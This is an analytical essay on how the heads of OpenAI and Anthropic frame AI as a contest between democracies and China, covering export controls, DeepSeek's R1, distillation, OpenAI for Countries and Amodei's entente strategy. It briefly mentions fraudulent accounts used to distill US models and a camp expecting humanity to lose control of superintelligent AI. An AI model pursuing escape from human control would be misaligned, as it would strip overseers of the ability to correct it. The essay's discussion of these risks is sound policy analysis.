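# How the leaders of frontier AI companies frame AI as a contest between democracies and China

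## What does it mean to say that democracies must win at AI?

Since 2024, the heads of several leading American AI companies have described AI development as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments, above all China's. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, presented it as a choice between AI shaped by the United States and its allies and AI shaped by authoritarian states. "There is no third option," he wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024, as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'*. Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes the Claude models, took much the same position two years later. The summary of its policy paper on the United States and China, *2028* (2026), opens with the words "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment."

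Saying that democracies must win at AI combines two framings that speakers can also use separately. Democratic-bloc rhetoric casts AI as a contest between allied democracies and authoritarian states. Race framing describes AI development as a race between countries that one side will win. In one paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest for advantage, but later in the paper it calls the competition "in large part a race for compute". The choice of word matters because people will accept sacrifices for a race that ends in a few years that they would not accept for a rivalry with no end.

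### An older idea

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own firms leading in key technologies. Robert Reich, then at Harvard and later US labor secretary, helped popularize the word with a 1987 essay in The Atlantic, when Americans were worried about competition from Japan. In *Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*, the economists Ostry and Nelson (1995) discuss the rise of techno-nationalism alongside the decline of American dominance and the high-tech conflicts of the 1980s. They saw a risk of trade and subsidy wars. They also argued that technology had begun to spread so fast that competitors caught up sooner, while firms needed open foreign markets to recover what they spent on high technology. A government that shuts a rival out of its technology therefore shuts its own firms out of a market, and American chipmakers have made that complaint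 about China policy for years.

The claim that democracies must win at AI assumes that one nation gains technological strength at the expense of others. In *Technology Globalization and Techno-nationalism*, Lynn and Salzman (2022) trace this idea to the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List, whose followers in Germany and Japan believed it. They think the idea is mostly wrong and policies based on it are futile. Imperial China punished the export of silkworms with death, and Britain forbade skilled artisans to leave and practice their trade abroad, but silk and spinning machinery spread anyway. Lynn and Salzman are less sure about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, because the surveillance risks of its equipment might outweigh the low price.

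These cases are evidence against the hope of keeping a technology to oneself permanently, but they are weaker evidence against the AI companies' usual claim that a lead of a year or two would matter a great deal if it came at the right time.

The think tank New America now defines techno-nationalism as a framework for US foreign policy, with geopolitical competition with China as one of its pillars. *AI Nationalism*, a 2018 essay by Ian Hogarth, did much to extend the idea to AI. Hogarth is a British technology investor who later chaired the government taskforce that became the UK's AI Safety Institute. He predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would unsettle the international order by creating vast businesses while destroying jobs, making new kinds of warfare possible, and eventually speeding up science. He thought governments would have to respond, and listed nine things they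 could do, roughly from the most common to the rarest, starting with research funding and ending with nationalizing key AI companies. He expected governments to make much more use of the drastic options.

His forecasts have a mixed record. He identified semiconductors as the weakest link in China's plans, but the nine do not include export controls on chips, arguably the measure that has mattered most since. He also predicted that Washington would not bring antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, because it would care more about strengthening its hand against China. As evidence, he cited Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". But the Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023.

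Hogarth predicted AI nationalism but said he did not endorse it. He called it a dangerous path and expected an arms race to speed up AI development. In the long run, he wanted AI to be a global public good under an organization somewhere between Wikipedia and the United Nations, and he named OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in that direction. Six years later, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that the only options were AI led by democracies or AI led by authoritarian governments.

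The US government described AI as a competition to be won before the company heads did. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". A critical essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, treats that report as the epitome of AI nationalism and objects that "arms race" talk makes AI a zero-sum game whose victor dominates everyone else. Hogarth had used "arms race" in a weaker sense, mainly as a figure of speech for a rivalry in which the value each side creates depends partly on its strength relative to the other.

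### How the rivalry took shape

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The year before, a program from the London company DeepMind had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, which Hogarth described as a "Sputnik moment" for China. Sixty million people watched the match live.

The plan had a weak point in compute, the industry's term for the chips and computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. When Hogarth wrote, China was importing $260 billion of semiconductor-related products a year, more than it spent on oil. Compute is also the input to AI that governments can most easily restrict. Researchers move and ideas leak, but Nvidia in California designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply.

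Export controls are government limits on selling such chips, and the equipment for making them, to other countries. The first Trump administration aimed them at individual companies, most prominently Huawei in 2019. On October 7, 2022, under President Biden, the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the department tightened the rules to cover those too. In April 2025 the second Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules, but it let them resume that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

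The export controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country. This gap comes up often in the debate. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

*Managing technological sovereignty*, a review of research on the semiconductor industry, finds that studies since 2018 overwhelmingly name techno-nationalism as the main driver of national chip strategies, whose goal has shifted from economic efficiency to secure supply.

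OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the October rules. Washington had adopted its central restriction on Chinese AI before chatbots made the company heads famous. Their later speeches therefore did not cause the controls, though they may have helped to keep or extend them.

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leach (2026) notes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that the word "lab" can mislead, because these organizations are closely tied to the largest technology companies and often work to support products more than science. For instance, Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

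On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose published scores in mathematics and coding came close to those of OpenAI's best public system. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. R1 drew much attention partly because DeepSeek released it with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the model's trained parameters and run or alter the model. Releasing open weights spreads a company's technology quickly and cheaply, but the developer cannot then withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards.

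R1 also made distillation a political subject. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs to copy some of its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but American companies complain that Chinese labs do it to theirs without permission. Anthropic describes thousands of fraudulent accounts that collect answers from US models. Anthropic calls the practice industrial espionage, but it also suggests that Congress clarify in law that such "distillation attacks" are illegal, which implies that current law leaves some doubt. Chips and distillation both affect the capability lead, the gap between the two sides' best models, which people usually state in months.

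These are the companies and executives who matter most to the debate:

| Country | Company | Head | Best known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | Sam Altman | ChatGPT |
| United States | Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Claude |
| United States | Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Gemini |
| United States | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Llama |
| United States | xAI | Elon Musk | Grok |
| United States | Microsoft | Satya Nadella | Copilot |
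| United States | Nvidia | Jensen Huang | AI chips |
| China | DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | R1 |
| China | Alibaba | Eddie Wu | Qwen |
| China | ByteDance | Liang Rubo | Doubao |
| China | Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Kimi |
| China | Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Zhang Peng | GLM |
| China | Tencent | Pony Ma | Hunyuan |
| China | Baidu | Robin Li | Ernie |
| China | Huawei | Ren Zhengfei | Ascend chips |

### Three claims in one sentence

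Someone who says that democracies must win at AI is usually claiming that AI will decide the balance of power, that the more democratic side ought to lead, and that a particular policy is therefore necessary. These three claims need different kinds of support.

The claim about power is a forecast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes its strongest form, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this view, AI systems will at some point be able to do AI research themselves. Progress will then accelerate, and whoever is ahead will pull further ahead, until rivals can't close even a lead that began small. The leader will turn this advantage into military technology, such as coordinated drone swarms or missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and will then be able to neutralize its rivals while suffering little damage itself.

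Any of these steps could fail, and the doctrine also depends on the builders being able to keep such a system under control. Amadori and colleagues describe two other camps that reject the conclusion. One expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI, in which case it hardly matters which country built it. The other expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without giving any state the means to overpower the rest. In a milder version of the forecast, close to Hogarth's comparison with oil, AI shifts the military and economic balance but does not settle it. That version is easier to believe, but it justifies less because a lead would be valuable rather than decisive.

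The claim that democracies should lead is mostly a value judgment. The best argument for it in Anthropic's paper is that authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could free them from that need. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on a flattering view of American politics. But a democracy leading is different from an American company leading, because voters have no direct say in what OpenAI or Anthropic does, only in the laws that bind them. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won an AI race might not remain stable internally.

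Even if both of these claims are true, they don't establish that Congress should tighten export controls, speed up permits for data centers, or pass a federal law that overrides state AI laws (known as preemption). Anyone defending one of these measures must also show that it would lengthen the democracies' lead by enough to justify its drawbacks and the options it rules out.

The case for export controls depends on more than a commitment to democracy. It holds only if chips are the real bottleneck for Chinese labs, smuggling and rented capacity abroad stay limited, and the shortage does not push China into building a competitive chip industry sooner than it otherwise would. Anthropic responds to the last concern that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers remain well behind. It may be right, but that depends on facts about manufacturing.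 Huang, whose company sells the chips, also wants American technology to lead, but he concludes instead that the United States should sell to China so that Chinese developers keep building on American hardware.

The same two claims can also support going slower. If a close race tempts companies to skimp on safety, as Anthropic says, a government might try to widen the lead, or it might prefer pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. On the day Altman's op-ed appeared, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). It agreed with him on better cybersecurity and clear export controls, but also called for more decisive action from Congress on AI safety, which he had not stressed.

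The policy could also be sound even if the inference fails. Controls on advanced chips might be justified simply because they keep those chips out of Chinese weapons, however AI affects the balance of power.

In political debate, people tend to merge these steps. Leach examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified, most of them from the technology industry. She found that participants used their accounts of what AI would do to argue for particular forms of governance, and described the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Calling a rule anti-American assumes that it would make the country lose its lead, and that assumption needs evidence.

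## How did OpenAI's chief executive come to call for a US-led coalition?

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman was asking governments to regulate companies like his own. He told a Senate hearing that a new federal agency should license and audit AI models, particularly those that could pose significant risks (Fortune, 2025). That same month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The three also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves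 each year.

The three men wanted people around the world to decide "democratically" what limits AI should have, but admitted they didn't yet know how to arrange this. By "democratically" they meant through public participation, and they did not divide countries into camps.

On June 10, 2023, Altman spoke by video to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit supported by China's science ministry and the city government. Zheng reports in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety* that Altman told the audience China had some of the best AI talent in the world, and that making advanced AI safe would take the best minds from everywhere. IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, noted that he also called for more exchanges between Chinese and American researchers. ChatGPT wasn't available in China, so he was not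 courting existing customers.

Altman did object to some regulation, saying in London a couple of weeks earlier that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its proposed AI law passed. But he presented his international proposals as being for all countries. After his tour of 25 cities, OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) reported that the policymakers the company met supported exploring a global framework for powerful AI.

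In a May 7 webinar, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), Altman said OpenAI was clearly on the side of the United States and its allies. But he also wanted AI to benefit people who happened to live under governments that Americans disagreed with, and said his company debated this all the time without finding an answer. He preferred a US-led coalition that was "fairly broadly inclusive". All members could build data centers if they accepted "rules of the club" on the most catastrophic harms, much as countries accept rules for nuclear material. He thought Washington should try hard to reach agreement with Beijing on the most serious safety issues, and he favored mandatory safety tests for very powerful models. He repeatedly warned that geopolitics was outside his expertise.

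Altman was already calling for a US-led coalition before he presented AI as a choice between two futures. The coalition he described in May had rules for its members and left open the possibility of a deal with China.

### The op-ed of July 2024

Eleven weeks later, in *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman described a choice between two futures to Washington Post readers. Either the US and its allies would spread AI's benefits and open up access to it, or authoritarians who controlled AI would use it to entrench and expand their power.

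Each of these futures specifies both who leads and how widely they share, but the two can vary independently. A democracy could lead and keep the gains for a few companies, or an authoritarian country could lead and give its models away. Altman left out both cases when he wrote that there was no third option.

He then argued that America's lead was "far from guaranteed". He cited authoritarian governments' willingness to spend enormous sums, Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world, and China's plan to lead by 2030. These are evidence of ambition, but he gave no estimate of how far behind China was or how quickly it was catching up. Near the end, he attributed the American lead to a political system that leaves companies, entrepreneurs and academics free to innovate. If that is the main cause, the lead should be fairly durable as long as the system lasts,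 and the need for an urgent new strategy is less obvious.

He also predicted that authoritarian governments would keep AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves, and that if they took the lead they would force American companies to hand over user data. He didn't explain how a lead in AI would give a foreign government that power over an American company. So far, the evidence is against the first prediction. DeepSeek released R1's weights six months after he made it, and other Chinese companies have kept publishing theirs, although Beijing could still tell them to stop.

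Altman said government and industry had to get four things right, beginning with security. He wanted them to develop defenses together against hackers who might steal model weights or training data. OpenAI would get public help in protecting its most valuable property, and the public would benefit too, because a thief could strip a stolen model of its safeguards. At Brookings, Altman had worried that a breach could undo much of the work of making AI safe.

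Altman's largest request was for infrastructure. He wanted policymakers to work with companies to build many more data centers and the power plants to run them, and he wanted the country to invest in training engineers and researchers. He compared this with the fiber-optic cables that had kept the United States at the center of the internet. OpenAI would gain a larger pool of people to hire and more computing power, which limits what it can train and how many customers it can serve. In an interview with Axios the day before the op-ed appeared, he asked state governments to do more about data centers, power, water and manufacturing. He had said at Brookings that he hoped private money would pay for most of the infrastructure, but that public funding would not be a bad thing.

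Altman called the rules on selling AI abroad "commercial diplomacy." He wanted Washington to clarify how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, training data and code could be kept in overseas data centers. He thought some of these might have to stay in the United States. Clear rules would make it easier for OpenAI to plan where to build and whose investment to accept. He also wanted open-source models to be available to developers in partner countries, because he expected this to strengthen the American position.

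Finally, he wanted new ways to set global norms, with a focus on safety and a role for poorer countries. An agency like the IAEA was now "just one potential model". Another was to link the AI safety institutes that Japan, Britain and others were creating, and add an investment fund to help countries that committed to "democratic AI protocols" expand their computing capacity. He also mentioned the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet addresses. The US government set it up in 1998, and it later became independent. Governments would convene these bodies and presumably pay for much of them. OpenAI would get more uniform rules across its markets, and the fund would create demand for the kind of infrastructure OpenAI uses.

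ICANN coordinates a shared system. Unlike the authority that Altman and his co-founders had proposed a year earlier, it has no inspectors who could stop a company from deploying a dangerous product.

Altman wrote in the op-ed that setting global norms would "require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". He didn't say whether China would help write the norms or only hear about them, and the condition on the investment fund seems to exclude China. Still, calling for dialogue is a significant concession in an essay that opens by describing two irreconcilable futures. He apparently thought the United States could compete with China for leadership and negotiate with it about safety, which is close to what he had said in May.

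### The first responses

The Center for AI Policy responded the same day. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called the safety component of Altman's agenda "vaporware", a software industry term for a product that a company announces but never delivers. The group complained that Altman asked for investments that would help his business but sought no immediate regulation, and that his proposed international organization was vague and far off. That October, the group's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) repeated the charge.

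The group lobbies for safety laws and was unlikely to be satisfied, but the text of the op-ed supports its main objection. Altman proposed no licenses, mandatory tests or penalties. At Brookings in May, he had supported safety tests for powerful models, so he asked for less in the op-ed than he had recently said he wanted.

The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* called Altman's worries about authoritarian control reasonable, but said his proposals resembled a wish list for OpenAI's profits. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Altman wanted to make AI companies a "national champion", and that every emerging technology sector asks for subsidies by claiming to be essential to American power. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, noted that Altman didn't mention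 the climate effects of the electricity involved. She also found it ironic that he feared hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI, since she thought such companies had stolen it from its creators.

Altman had asked only for clarity about how the government would implement export controls, though GZERO Media also reported that he wanted additional ones. A company hoping to build abroad could want that clarity even if it preferred looser controls.

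Altman presented the issue as nonpartisan. He told Axios that "we need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here", and that OpenAI would work with whoever became president. GZERO Media connected the timing to the election, which had just become a toss-up after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate. That may be right, but Altman had already proposed the coalition in his May remarks, when Biden was still running.

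### OpenAI for Countries and the 2025 testimony

In May 2025 OpenAI offered governments a way to join the coalition through a program called OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). The program extended Stargate, the $500 billion program of American data centers that OpenAI had launched that January with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI offered to help partner countries build data centers, provide their citizens with a customized ChatGPT and set up a fund for local start-ups, partly with its own capital. In return, partners would invest in Stargate. The company aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

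Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, explained the program in the same terms as the op-ed. He said in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. A partner government would join a political bloc and also become a customer and an investor.

OpenAI now defined "democratic AI" as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and a free market with real competition. These principles are reasonable, but a government can accept all of them on paper without holding an election. The company also promised AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country", and Axios said one of the big open questions was how far OpenAI would customize ChatGPT. A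 government that censors its press could describe censorship as a local need. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI be 'democratic'?* (2025) said the term's meaning was not yet clear.

In a note on security for the program, OpenAI listed a broad international coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI" as one of its principles. Altman's 2024 coalition was meant to ensure that a democratic vision for AI prevailed. Under the new wording, members were also to promote American products, a change that could matter to a French or Japanese company building its own models.

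Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee the day after the announcement, at a hearing titled *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying America had to beat China, and spent much of his statement criticizing European regulation. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman repeated the op-ed's contrast almost word for word, saying that an American-led AI built on democratic values had to prevail over an authoritarian one. He also repeated that infrastructure is destiny, adding "and we need a lot more of it".

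The rest of the 2024 agenda had shrunk. In his written statement Altman described OpenAI for Countries and the investment it would bring, but he didn't mention an international safety body or dialogue with China, and he never named China at all. He said that artificial general intelligence, which he loosely defined as AI that can tackle complex problems at human level in many fields, would probably arrive during President Trump's term. In 2023 he had argued that the approach of even more powerful systems justified international inspection, but now he gave the shorter timeline while asking for more chips and energy.

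Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop AI standards. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president, but Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift for industry leaders such as Altman, who were now urging lawmakers to take a hands-off approach.

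OpenAI was more explicit about China as the rival when it addressed Europeans. A month after the hearing, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) warned that China was making real progress on an "autocratic version of AI". It recalled how the United States and Europe had built the world's financial system together and proposed a similar approach to AI, although Cruz had just held up Europe as the example to avoid.

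### What was new in July 2026

On July 27, 2026, *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman still saw AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarians. The article mostly restated the 2024 op-ed. That summer, Altman had added a different account of who the authoritarians might be.

On the Relentless podcast, Altman said that the fight of the moment was between "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and that it would be very bad if a single company or government controlled AI. According to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026), he also said that trading liberty for safety had always been a net loss for humanity in the long term. In 2024 he had described the danger as coming from foreign governments, but now he saw that it could come from an American company, or from well-meaning people who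 overreact to AI's risks.

The call for a coalition arose from a dispute over open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. Some US officials wanted to restrict access to Chinese models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models and not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful copying. Anthropic was the only major frontier lab that neither signed nor supported the letter. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the signatories were sincere. OpenAI was opposing restrictions on Chinese models two years after Altman had asked the world to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI.

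These positions are compatible if the danger is concentrated power, because a model that anyone can run is then fairly safe politically, wherever it comes from. But that makes the developer's nationality less important than it was in the op-ed. OpenAI is also an awkward advocate for dispersed power because, as News Anyway pointed out, it keeps its models proprietary. That is true of its main products, although TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* counts two open-weight releases.

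Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides in the debate over how freely AI should spread, and he has kept doing so. In September he supported a call by Anthropic's Amodei to slow the development of the most powerful models. In October he told Politico that the world should accept some harm for the sake of AI's benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). According to Adevărul's *Lumea ar trebui să accepte că se vor întâmpla și lucruri rele*, a Romanian account of the same interview, he rejected the idea that one lab in San Francisco should hold the technology to keep everyone safe. He added that he did not accept truly catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI.

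### Which countries and uses the choice leaves out

Parts of Altman's position date from 2023, when he and his co-founders warned that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime and wanted to spare weaker models from licenses and audits. Since 2024 he has consistently wanted American leadership, far more infrastructure and wide access to AI. He treated the international authority with powers of inspection as one option among several in 2024, and left it out of his written testimony in 2025. I would not read too much into one short statement to a committee interested in competitiveness, but the shift away from an international authority is clear.

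Many real cases don't fit the two-way choice. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies without competitive national elections, became OpenAI's first announced partner under OpenAI for Countries. Counting it on the democratic side makes membership depend on whose technology a country uses, while leaving it out means OpenAI is helping a government outside the democratic camp build computing capacity. A hospital in a democracy might also run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. No Chinese official would control those servers, though the model may still carry biases or hidden flaws from its training.

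Democratic governments can also want uses of AI that OpenAI's own definition rules out, and the US lead in AI does not show whether they will get them. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit "any lawful use" of its models. Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

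Allies have another reason to doubt that there are only two options. Washington had placed export controls on Fable, another Anthropic model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reported their removal at the start of July. The controls showed that a country that depends on American AI can lose access to it through a decision its voters have no say in. Prospect expects governments to respond by developing their own tools, possibly from Chinese code.

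Altman could reply that he was describing who sets global standards, not classifying every country or use. That claim is easier to defend, and American leadership may well make good standards more likely. But it makes the choice a matter of degree, and it doesn't settle how much safety regulation the leading country should have, a question he answered quite differently in 2023.

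## How does Anthropic's chief executive argue that democracies must lead?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for democratic leadership in AI at far greater length than Altman, in four essays: *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Anthropic published its *2028* paper in May 2026. Amodei's position is easier to test than Altman's because he explains what he thinks a lead would achieve, roughly how long it could last and what democracies should not do with it.

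He never sets the argument out step by step, but the essays together contain six premises:

1. Powerful AI is probably only a few years away.
2. A country that has it while its rivals do not will be able to dominate them militarily and economically.
3. It would free authoritarian rulers from depending on people to carry out repression.
4. Advanced chips are the main bottleneck in building it, and China cannot make enough of them.
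5. Democracies can therefore secure a lead by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China.
6. With that lead, democracies can set the rules for AI and bargain with authoritarian governments from a position of strength.

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on a task by itself for days or weeks, and can be run by its owner in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

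The argument depends heavily on timing. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, Amodei doubts that withholding chips can delay authoritarian countries by more than a few years, because after that they will make their own. The controls can be decisive only if powerful AI arrives within those few years. In January 2025, he thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026, he thought it was likely if existing trends continued for another year or two. His expected date has slipped by perhaps a year, which is a small error for such a forecast but matters more when the strategy has only a few years to work.

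Amodei says he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further off, because China is determined to build its own chip industry and sales would only help it in the meantime. He may be right, but if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, democracies could lose their lead before they can use it to govern the technology.

### The entente strategy

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, but Amodei was much less hopeful about politics. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace, and some reason for worry, because it would probably improve propaganda and surveillance.

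Amodei's "current guess" at the best response was an entente strategy, a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organization that often advises the government. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference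 to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

It is hard to see why China's government would take this deal. In the same essay, Amodei hoped that democracies would use their better AI to get uncensored information into authoritarian countries. He imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In January 2026 he also wanted democratic intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A ruling party that read these passages could reasonably conclude that it would lose power if it gave up the competition, and it would then keep competing however good the benefits were. The coalition might still contain such a government by force, but it would have less to bargain with than Amodei suggests.

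Amodei denies that he wants to keep AI's benefits from anyone. In a footnote to his essay on DeepSeek, he says the goal is to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should get the advances in science and medicine. He later discussed the tension between export controls and his belief that AI will broadly improve human life on the podcast ChinaTalk in February 2025. But the same chips serve both military and scientific uses, so a country that cannot get them would have to obtain many of the benefits as a service from foreign companies, whose governments could cut off access.

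Amodei described the coalition in more detail in June 2026. Members would share chips freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their AI safety rules, defend one another, help spread AI-enabled medicines and cooperate if automation caused a jobs crisis. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt civil-liberties safeguards at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries prepared to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

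This version is more open because a country could qualify by how it uses AI, even if it was not a natural ally. A monarchy could perhaps join by accepting limits on surveillance, while China would first have to dismantle much of its system. Amodei adds that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. He does not say who would decide whether a member had broken the terms, or what would happen if the United States broke them.

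### Why cheap models didn't change his mind about chips

When DeepSeek released R1, many people took its reported low cost as evidence that the export controls had failed. Amodei replied within days that R1 made the controls more important.

Amodei began with the cost of DeepSeek's models. Commentators had compared the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported spending to train V3, the model on which it built R1, with American companies' entire budgets, which ran to billions. Amodei said Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, and he estimated that the cost of training a model of any given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also estimated that V3 was weaker than the best American models by a factor of about two, so a Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier would have been on trend. He thought it was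 new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected saving.

Amodei then argued that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because more capable models are so valuable that companies spend the savings on training them. If a technique halves the cost of a model, a lab with twice as many chips as its competitor can still train a model twice as large. He expected powerful AI to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. He wrote that a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

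He concluded that there were two possible outcomes in 2026 and 2027. If China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead because it could put more of its talent and capital into military uses. If China did not get them, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. He said only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

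Amodei's reasoning about costs holds up well, because DeepSeek's efficiency gains were available to everyone and so did not by themselves make chips less valuable. His confidence in enforcement looks less justified now. In January 2025 he thought the controls were working and that the government was closing the loopholes. By May 2026 Anthropic was calling China's evasion "an open secret". It cited federal charges accusing a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is more than Amodei thought a smuggler could hide, though well short of the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide. He also had not mentioned renting chips abroad, which requires no smuggling.

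Anthropic's reading of this evidence supports tighter controls whether Chinese labs fall behind or keep up. When they fall behind, it credits the controls, and when they keep up, it attributes this mainly to loopholes and distillation, along with the labs' real talent. It would be fairer to predict, before a particular loophole closes, how much the gap should widen afterward.

### Would the leader dominate?

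In June 2026, Amodei wrote that a nation facing another three years ahead in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He imagined a country assigning ten million of its hundred million virtual geniuses to military strategy, ten million to making drones, ten million to weapons research, and so on.

The Marines had rifles, ships and an industrial economy behind them. An AI system can produce designs and plans quickly, but factories still have to build the drones. In 2024 Amodei himself stressed that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what AI could do, and for that reason he expected AI's ability to build better AI to matter less than people might imagine. He worries about a world in which both countries have powerful AI partly because China has a large industrial base, which it would still have if its models were behind. AI would no doubt speed up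 manufacturing too, and the effect could be overwhelming over ten years, but that is much less certain over one or two.

Since then Amodei has become more worried about AI that builds AI. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, and that AI systems might be only one or two years from building the next generation by themselves. As in the dominance doctrine, this could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He describes this as a risk rather than a certainty, but the case for urgency is considerably weaker without that risk.

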